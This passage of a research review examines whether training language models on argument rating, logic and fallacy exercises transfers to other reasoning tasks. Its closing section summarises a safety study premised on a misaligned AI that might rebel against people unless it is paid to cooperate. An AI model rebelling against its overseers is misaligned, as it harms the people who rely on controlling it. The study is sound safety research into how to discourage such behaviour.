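| DeepSeek-R1-32b | 0.513 | 0.562 | 0.903 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.377 | 0.419 | 0.893 | 0.872 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.542 | 0.518 | 0.897 | 0.840 |
| Mistral-22b | 0.554 | 0.529 | 0.912 | 0.890 |
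| Qwen3-4b | 0.381 | 0.451 | 0.876 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32b | 0.388 | 0.280 | 0.895 | 0.803 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.562 | 0.477 | 0.872 | 0.818 |

Half of the models rated arguments better after training on the other tasks than after training on rating itself. DeepSeek-R1-32b, for example, had an F1 of 0.562 after training on the other tasks and 0.513 after training on rating. Ajjour and colleagues interpret the DeepSeek models' results as a sign that some models can transfer the skill of judging quality to new tasks.

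However, training on the rating task itself had little chance to help, because its dataset is small. The arguments come from Wachsmuth and colleagues' collection of about 300, and the 60/20/20 split that ArgBench uses for datasets with no official test set leaves about 180 for training and 60 for testing. The other tasks supply up to 3,000 examples each, and one of them also involves rating arguments under the same taxonomy. With 60 test arguments, an advantage of 0.049 could come from just three or four of them.

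Neither column gives the same model's score before training, so we can't tell from the 0.562 how much the other tasks helped. The only model in the comparison without this training is GPT-4.1, which scored 0.504 on rating and 0.867 on ad hominem attacks. The high ad hominem scores are also less surprising because ad hominem is one of the fallacy labels in another ArgBench task, so the models had already trained on something very similar.

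On the remaining three tasks, models trained on other tasks always did worse than models trained on the task itself. When they judged how similar two arguments were, their scores were lower by 0.028 to 0.276. For writing counterarguments, the automatic score fell only slightly, from 0.825 to 0.791 for Mistral-22b, but this score measures resemblance to a reference text. When three people rated 50 of the counterarguments on a five-point scale, Mistral-22b's average for argumentativeness dropped from 3.49 to 2.68.

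In a follow-up, Ajjour and colleagues tested which group of tasks best prepares a model for the target task. They trained Mistral-22b on one group and then on the target task.

| Training before the target task | Marking the parts of an argument | Similarity | Rating | Ad hominem | Counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.636 | 0.554 | 0.912 | 0.825 |
| Finding arguments in texts | 0.194 | 0.479 | 0.552 | 0.908 | 0.803 |
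| Stance, topic and similar tasks | 0.183 | 0.598 | 0.540 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| Judging quality | 0.118 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Reasoning about arguments | 0.097 | 0.486 | 0.534 | 0.909 | 0.800 |
| Writing arguments | 0.058 | 0.524 | 0.544 | 0.906 | 0.799 |

They conclude that training a model to find arguments in texts is the best preparation for most of the targets. The first row is less encouraging, because in all 25 cases the model did best with no preparation. The earlier training may have changed the model in ways that the later training could not fully undo. Training the model on unrelated texts first would show whether argumentation tasks are particularly bad preparation or whether any long earlier training lowers performance as much.

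The studies by Fromm and colleagues and by Ajjour and colleagues tested transfer only to argumentation tasks, so they cannot show whether the models became better at, for example, mathematics or planning a journey.

### Training on valid argument patterns

In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) modelled their training texts on a critical-thinking course. They wrote 71 valid argument patterns and used a program to fill them with content about subjects such as relatives, football fans and shampoo buyers. In one text, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, so no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-2 on thousands of these texts, mixed with an equal number of extracts from news stories and books.

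Some copies saw only three patterns:

- All F are G, and a is F, so a is G.
- All F are G, so whatever is not G is not F.
- All F are G and all G are H, so all F are H.

The largest of these copies was then given the prompt "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes…", which follows a fourth argument pattern. It wrote "is not a philosopher" in all 100 attempts. The original GPT-2 did so only twice, and more often wrote that Hermes was immortal or even mortal. The smallest copy, after the same training, also got it right only twice, and otherwise strayed to unrelated subjects such as shampoo. The larger model could apparently build on abilities that the smaller one lacked.

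The models still had difficulty with negation after training. For patterns absent from their training, they ended the conclusion with the right term 85% of the time, up from 21% before training. When they also had to supply any missing "not", they were right 60% of the time and wrote the exact opposite of the right conclusion 17% of the time, up from 1.5% before training.

The researchers also tested the models on four tasks they had not been trained on. In two of these, GLUE's diagnostic set and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on the GLUE set rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. On SNLI it rose by up to 8 points for the two smaller models and fell for the largest. Training made no difference on LogiQA, a collection of questions from China's civil service examination, or on choosing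 the missing premise of an everyday argument.

Betz and colleagues regard the GLUE result as their clearest evidence of transfer, but they compared the trained models only with the original GPT-2. They tested whether "the girl is eating food" follows from "the girl is eating a pizza" by measuring how much more predictable the sentence about food became after the words "Therefore," or "This rules out that". The trained models had just read thousands of arguments and would be used to such phrases, which might explain the result. Comparing them with models trained on the same texts with the conclusions shuffled would show whether the logic mattered or only the wording.

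The gains also did not extend to LogiQA or the missing-premise task, where they would be most welcome. Both require a reader to work out what an ordinary argument takes for granted, whereas judging whether one sentence follows from another is close to what the models had practised.

### Training on fallacies

Betz and colleagues suggested adding fallacies to the course, since a model also has to recognise when nothing follows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reason from Fallacy*, built a dataset for this purpose. Starting from 67 simple statements, they had GPT-4 write a fallacious argument of 12 different types for each. For "Peter visited China last year", one result was that Peter is a European, so all Europeans have been to China. People checked the 804 arguments, and the researchers turned them into five kinds of exercise:

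1. Say whether an argument contains a fallacy.
2. Pick out the argument that commits a named fallacy.
3. Choose the conclusion that a named fallacy would draw from a premise.
4. Choose the premise that would lead to a given conclusion by that fallacy.
5. Correct the argument.

They trained five models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on about 2,900 examples of the first four exercises and the practice questions from four logic tests. For comparison, they trained some copies of the models on the practice questions alone, and others on the practice questions plus an equal number of examples from Jin and colleagues' fallacy collection.

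Training on the new exercises raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and test, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Training on Jin's collection lowered accuracy in 14 of the 20 and raised it in five. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 40.6%. The gains from the new exercises therefore probably didn't come just from seeing more text about fallacies.

Li and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a model has to learn why an argument is fallacious and how to repair it, not just what the fallacy is called. Their tests fit this explanation poorly. They retrained LLaMA2-13B several times, leaving out one kind of exercise each time. Its gain averaged 3.7 points across the four tests when it trained on all four exercises. The average gain fell to 1.4 points without the second exercise, which is mostly about naming fallacies, but only to 2.4 without the third, which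 is about why arguments are fallacious. Differences of this size could be chance, but the naming exercises seem to have been at least as useful as the others.

The poor results with Jin's collection could have simpler explanations. Li and colleagues describe it as messy, with definitions and quiz questions mixed in with the examples. Their own exercises are clean multiple-choice texts written by GPT-4, and two of the four tests are also multiple-choice. Multiple-choice exercises written by GPT-4 on another subject, such as geography, would have been a stronger control.

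The study shows that fallacy exercises can add something to training on logic questions. Even with that control, it would not show transfer to unfamiliar tasks, because every model had been trained for the tests. The models also date from 2023, and newer ones may gain less. Without any training on the first exercise, GPT-4 was already right 86% of the time, while LLaMA2-7B was right slightly less than half the time.

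### Training on formal logic

Training on program-generated logic produces the widest gains. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* that human-written texts are a poor source of reasoning practice, since online debates are full of fallacies. Their program builds a symbolic proof of one to eight steps and translates it into English. A model receives the facts and a hypothesis and must write the steps that prove or disprove the hypothesis.

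The program fills the proofs with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. Morishita and colleagues point out that a learner can never determine from examples alone how far a rule extends. If every training example about "if F, then G" mentioned the Earth, a model could learn a rule that works only for statements about the Earth. Random content shows that the subject doesn't matter. It also makes a conclusion's plausibility useless for judging whether it follows, so this training might reduce belief bias, if Bertolazzi and colleagues are right that models learn the bias from their training texts.

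The exercises also teach models to recognize when a conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a tank fills if the pump is on and the valve is open, and the pump is on. This doesn't show that the tank fills, because the valve may be shut. In early trials, models trained only on valid steps often drew the conclusion anyway. The program therefore adds as many as 20 distracting statements to a problem, many of which are nearly sufficient for a proof but lack one condition. Of the training materials described so far, this comes closest to practice in telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

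No corpus can include every valid rule, because there are infinitely many. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that a small set of basic rules is enough to derive every valid rule in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not" and "if". *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023) introduced Morishita's earlier corpus, which used these basic rules. Models trained on them handled new rules better than models trained on other rules. Since models have trouble with long proofs, the 2024 corpus also includes some shortcuts, such as "if F then G, so if not G then not F", for a total of about 50 rules.

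Morishita and colleagues tested the trained models, including Llama-3.1-70B, on 31 benchmarks. Scores rose by up to 30 points on logical reasoning, up to 10 on mathematics and programming, and up to 6 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Gains on various other tasks were at most 2 points.

The improvement in mathematics and programming is the best evidence in any of these studies that practice with valid and invalid inferences helps with other kinds of reasoning. The researchers also compared their corpus with three older ones and with versions that each lacked one feature, such as the distracting statements. The full corpus produced the largest gains, which suggests that the design of the exercises matters. But a comparison between logic corpora can't show how much the same amount of training on something other than logic would have helped.

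The random statements in such training can also displace what a model knows about the world, and Morishita and colleagues found it critically important to use a training method that prevents this forgetting. Betz and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-2, whose perplexity on Wikipedia articles (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) was 1.5 times as high after their training as before. When a study finds no transfer, the training may therefore have improved the model's reasoning but also damaged its knowledge.

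These exercises are very different from rating arguments for a speech. A proof states all its premises and is either valid or invalid, so a model never has to decide whether a premise is believable or whether the evidence is sufficient. Even if training on logic makes a model better at mathematics, training on IBM-30k might not.

### Argument judgement before and after other training

Conversely, training on something else could improve how well a model judges arguments. Extended thinking, a product of such training, made almost no difference in Cooper and colleagues' tests, but those tests compared finished models. A better test is to have the same model rate the same critiques before and after some training, as the study of risk-averse agents did with Cooper and colleagues' LMCA dataset.

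That study was aimed at AI safety. An AI system with bad goals might cooperate with people for a modest payment, instead of rebelling, if it strongly preferred a small certain gain to a large uncertain one. Dhoot and colleagues described such a character in first-person statements, for example that additional money is worth less and less to it. They put this description in the instructions of a copy of the model, which they used as the teacher, and trained the student to respond as the teacher did without seeing the description.

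The training strongly affected Google's two Gemma models. On Gemma-4-12B, the share of suitably cautious choices rose from about 10% early in training to between 65% and 86% at the end, depending on which of 12 descriptions the researchers used.

Both Gemma models also rated 747 critiques from LMCA. The table gives their average scores on Cooper and colleagues' custom loss, where lower is better.

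| Training | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.318 |
| Risk-averse character (12 versions) | 0.341–0.357 | 0.310–0.324 |
| Risk-neutral character | 0.346 | 0.319 |
| Risk-seeking character | 0.352 | 0.314 |
| Keeper of a mineral collection | 0.378 | 0.347 |

Training the models to be risk-averse had no measurable effect on how well they judged arguments. Most of the 12 risk-averse versions did very slightly better than the original models, but all 12 results lie within the original models' 95% confidence intervals, which extend about 0.017 in each direction. The test is precise enough to detect a substantial change. On the same type of loss, GPT-5's loss against Emery Cooper's ratings was 0.045 to 0.069 higher than her colleagues'. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale, because Dhoot and colleagues wrote their own instructions for the raters and their losses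 are not directly comparable with the published ones.

The result covers only one family of models. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the comparison because most of the larger Qwen model's responses were cut off before it gave its ratings.

The mineral collector was the only character that made the ratings worse than the original model's confidence interval, and it did so in both Gemma models. Its description contains nothing about arguments or risk. If it had been the only control, risk-averse training would have appeared to improve argument judgement by 0.02 to 0.04, when most of that difference came from the control getting worse. An experiment on transfer therefore needs scores from the original model as well as from a control, and preferably from more than one control.
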